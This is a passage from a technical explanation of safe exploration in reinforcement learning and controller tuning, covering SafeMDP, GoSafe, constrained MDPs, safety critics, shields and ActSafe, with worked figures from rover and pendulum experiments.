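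SafeMDP assumes that actions are deterministic and that the agent knows where each one leads, so only g is unknown. The agent also needs a starting set in which it can travel between any two states, though a single state with an action that leads back to it is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent then never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to an accuracy of ε. The proof uses the same formula for the width of the bounds as the original SafeOpt, so it also depends on a norm that nobody can measure.

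Turchetta and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with height data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The simulated rover moved one metre at a time in one of four directions. It could climb slopes of up to 30°, but the search used a limit of 25° as a safety margin. Over one metre, the two limits differ by 11 cm of height, about one and a half times the standard deviation of the measurement noise.

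The limit applied to moves instead of places, because the rover could drive down slopes that it couldn't climb. An artificial state for each action allowed the algorithm to handle this. The area included a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Each strategy ran for 525 rounds or until the rover attempted an unsafe move.

| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
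| No search for states that enlarge the safe set | safe, but explored only a small part |
| No check for a way back | soon got stuck without a safe path to its next target |
| No slope limit | crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The third and fourth rows show that the slope limit and the check for a way back are both necessary. The test used only one area and one starting point, so it is weak evidence of how often SafeMDP would fail. Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the model's parameters to get both safety and good exploration. They replaced the theoretical width of the bounds with a constant, which under their formula puts the bounds about 1.4 standard deviations either side of the mean. If the model is correct, a move right at the edge of the safe set then has about an 8% chance of exceeding the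 25° limit, though the margin between 25° and 30° makes an accident less likely.

A rover that only has to reach a goal doesn't need to explore everything. GoOSE, the add-on by Turchetta et al. that investigates safety only as far as a proposed decision requires, also works in MDPs. They tested it on 64 start-goal pairs from 16 places on Mars, where it needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path. Much of this gain probably comes from using the goal's location, which SafeMDP can't do. With a third method, SEO, the rover drove far less while exploring than with either of the others, but SEO took about five times as much computing time as SafeMDP and isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

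### Interrupting a run before it fails

The state of a machine is also useful in controller tuning. SafeOpt chooses a gain, waits for the run to end and then records the largest tilt, so it makes no use of the chance to intervene during the run. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses that chance to test settings that may be unsafe. It monitors the state during the run and switches to a controller known to work before the machine fails.

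The difficulty is knowing when it is too late to switch. On the cart-pole, the tilt alone doesn't settle this, because a pole that is falling fast is harder to save. Suppose the pole's centre of mass is r = 0.5 m from the hinge, and the cart can accelerate at u = 5 m/s². If we ignore friction and the ends of the track, the motor can save a leaning pole only if it is falling more slowly than

2 √(G/r) sin((27° − ψ)/2), with G = √(g₀² + u²),

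where ψ is the tilt and g₀ the acceleration due to gravity. At a tilt of 10° the highest speed is about 80° per second, and at 20° it is about 33° per second. A particular backup controller may manage less than this, and GoSafe has to find out how much without knowing the equation.

It therefore extends the safe set from settings to pairs of a setting and a starting state. The search has three stages:

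- In the first, it runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state until it can learn nothing more there.
- In the second, it also varies the starting state, for example by releasing the pole at a slight tilt. This shows from which states each safe controller can recover.
- In the third, it tries settings from anywhere in the range. If the state gets close to the edge of the region from which recovery is certain, a safe controller takes over.

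If a run in the third stage finishes without an interruption, its setting is safe, even if a band of failing settings separates it from the starting point. The search then returns to the first stage to explore the new region. An interruption doesn't prove that a setting is bad, so GoSafe may retry it later if the set of recoverable states has grown. The second stage comes before the third because, without it, the known recoverable region would be small and the third stage would interrupt most runs needlessly.

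GoSafe's safety guarantee holds with high probability. It requires everything that SafeOpt's does, including the norm bound and a safe start, plus continuous measurement of the full state. GoSafe can find the best setting only if that setting's run stays inside the region from which GoSafe can learn to recover. A controller that swings the pole far out before catching it might be the best, but GoSafe would interrupt it every time.

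Baumann and colleagues tested the method on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole on the end of a rotating arm. They tuned two gains and required both the arm and the pole to stay within 90° of their target positions. The sensors measured the state 50 times a second. A pole moving at 80° per second would turn 1.6° between readings, so the switch to the backup needs a safety margin. The backup took over as soon as the lower bound on the distance to the limits fell below 1 radian (57°).

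The search ran 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second. In the third stage, it interrupted most trials but eventually found a second safe region, whose best controller was slightly better than the first region's. The pole did not drop in any run.

For comparison, they ran expected improvement weighted by the probability of success twice. It found a similar controller after 28 trials with 10 failures in the first run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in the second. GoSafe had used 120 trials before it started looking for the second region. By the break-even calculation from the previous section, GoSafe is preferable only if one failure is worse than (120 − 28)/10 ≈ 9 extra trials compared with the first run, or (120 − 18)/7 ≈ 15 compared with the second. Both figures are lower limits, because they leave out the third stage. The weighted rule also used a lengthscale ten times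 as long for the gains, which Baumann and colleagues chose to make it explore faster.

### Limiting the average instead of every run

Most research on safety in reinforcement learning uses a weaker requirement than SafeMDP or GoSafe. A *constrained* MDP sets a limit on the expected total harm in a run:

minimise E[Σ f(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ v(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where f is the cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ, v measures the harm done in that step, and d is the limit. Reinforcement learning usually maximises a reward, which is the same as minimising a cost with the opposite sign. If v is 1 for every collision and d is 1, a robot that collides exactly once in every run satisfies the constraint. So does one that has 99 clean runs and then 100 collisions in the next.

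Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a well-known method for this problem. It changes the policy in small steps, each chosen so that the predicted expected harm stays within the limit. The prediction relies on harm recorded in earlier runs, so the method learns partly from failures. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) groups it with other methods for constrained MDPs that don't ensure safety during learning.

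The limit d is hard to choose in advance. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), the amount of violation an agent needs to make progress varies widely between tasks. It was about 17 in the hardest navigation tasks, about 10 in a task called PointPush, and well below 1 in tasks where the agent had to limit its speed or run in a circle. It also depended on the algorithm and the neural network. *SB-TRPO* argues for setting d to zero. Since v is never negative, its expected total can be zero only if violations have probability zero. A zero limit constrains the final policy, but it doesn't prevent failures while the agent is still learning.

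A method can come close to meeting its constraints on average and still break them in most iterations. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two methods, ZO-LBPG and ZPGPD-HF, over 2,000 iterations with ten random seeds. ZO-LBPG never broke a constraint, even with the extra policies it ran only to explore. ZPGPD-HF broke the constraints in about two thirds of its iterations, but its average margin in the second half of training was close to zero, as its theory predicts, because safe policies offset unsafe ones. The researchers had chosen its step sizes to bring that average as close to zero as possible, so a more cautious choice might have led to fewer violations.

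A theorem that guarantees zero violations may also cover only part of the training. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, an agent has no violations after a first phase in which it estimates how its environment works. Violations can occur during that phase, and the proof limits only their total. The bound on the phase's length contains the term H⁴|S|²|A|, where H is the number of steps in a run, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For a small problem with 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, this term is 400 million before any other factors. Such bounds are usually loose, but the term shows how quickly the first phase could grow with the size of the problem.

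Barrier methods try to keep every policy feasible instead. They add a term to the cost that grows without limit near the constraint:

f(θ) − η ln(c − g(θ)),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and η sets the strength of the barrier. The push away from the limit is proportional to 1/(c − g), so it is ten times as strong at a margin of 0.1 as at a margin of 1. As and colleagues cite a barrier method that learned to navigate from camera images. They object that such methods only move towards a lower cost and never explore in order to enlarge the safe set, so they can miss better policies.

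### Safety critics and shields

A *safety critic* is the nearest equivalent of a feasibility model. The GP classifier predicts whether a whole run with a given setting will succeed. A critic predicts the probability q(s, a) that the agent will fail at some later point if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If failures end the run, the prediction obeys

q(s, a) = P(the next step fails) + P(it doesn't) × (average q afterwards).

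In the four-state example, moving from the camp to the hollow doesn't itself cause a failure. If the scree is really too steep and the rover has to keep moving, it will fail one step later. The critic's value for the move is then 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. A well-trained critic can therefore recognise a trap without a separate check for a way back.

To learn this value, however, the critic needs examples of rovers that entered the hollow and failed on the scree, as any model trained on success and failure labels needs examples of failure. Engineers can collect these examples in a simulator if it reproduces the ways the real machine fails. Critics are usually neural networks, which don't return to a cautious prior far from their data as Gaussian processes do, so they may make confident but wrong predictions in untested states. The practical results are nevertheless strong, according to As and colleagues,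 and include demonstrations of safe policies on real hardware.

A *shield*, or safety filter, checks whether each action from the policy is safe before the machine carries it out, and replaces any that fail the check. The check can use a critic, a model of the machine or a set of fixed rules. GoSafe's switch to a backup controller is similar, but the backup replaces the policy for the rest of the run.

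According to As and colleagues, the main advantage of a shield is that engineers can add it to almost any learning method, but it can make exploration arbitrarily bad. For example, if the best route leads through a narrow doorway and the shield blocks the robot every time, the robot never finds out what lies behind it. If the shield's rules are fixed, more training won't change this. SafeMDP, in contrast, would look for a safe place from which to learn more about the doorway.

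### What carries over to large policies

Controller tuning usually involves fewer than ten parameters and a few dozen trials. A neural-network policy has thousands or millions of parameters, and training it without a model of the machine typically takes millions of interactions, according to Stenger and colleagues. A Gaussian process over the policy's parameters is impractical at either scale. The time for a direct solution grows with the cube of the number of data points, so going from 50 points to a million makes it 8 trillion times slower. Faster approximations exist, but in a space with a million dimensions, a few trials still provide almost no information about most other policies.

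Explicit safe sets of policies fail for the same reason. As and colleagues observe that methods which maintain them have remained limited to simple controllers with few parameters. Their method, ActSafe, models how the machine's state changes after each action. The cart-pole's state consists of four numbers, however many parameters the policy has. ActSafe considers every model of the machine that is still compatible with the data and calculates a policy's expected harm under the worst of them. If this is within the limit d, the policy is safe to run.

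The search starts with policies already known to be safe, which may come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. For a fixed number of runs, it picks the safe policy whose path leads through the states and actions where the model is most uncertain. After that, it picks the policy with the best predicted result. This approach applies StageOpt's two stages to a model of the machine.

The theory behind ActSafe still requires tiny steps. To certify a new policy, it adds a worst-case allowance for the difference from a policy that is already safe. If the actions of the two policies differ by Δ at every step, the allowance is

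T × (L_c Δ + T C L_f Δ / σ),

as long as Δ is small. T is the number of steps in a run, C the greatest possible harm per step, and σ the random disturbance of the machine, while L_c and L_f limit how fast the harm and the machine's response can change. Suppose T is 100, σ is 0.1 and the other constants are 1. If the known policy has room for one more collision within the limit, the actions of the new one may differ from it by only about 0.00001.

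As and colleagues therefore also built a practical version, which can use a neural network as its model and learn from camera images. They report significantly fewer constraint violations than with other methods. Violations can still occur, and because the limit applies to the expected total, even a policy within it can have collisions.

Guarantees that hold only for each step also weaken over long training, because the risk adds up. To keep the chance of any failure in a million steps below 5%, the risk per step must be about one in 20 million. No test on a real machine could confirm such a low rate before training starts.

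The parts of the approach that scale best don't depend on the number of policy parameters. An agent can start from known safe behaviour, assume the worst where its model is uncertain, and keep a route back to safe states or a backup controller available. These measures need a model of the machine's state, which is realistic for a cart-pole or a rover on a map but much harder for a robot that relies on camera images and works around people.

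Engineers can also reduce the number of parameters to search on the machine. Stenger and colleagues cite work that used simulations to cut a robot's search space from 50 parameters to 2. With so few parameters, the methods for tuning by whole trials apply again, provided that someone can reset the machine after each trial.
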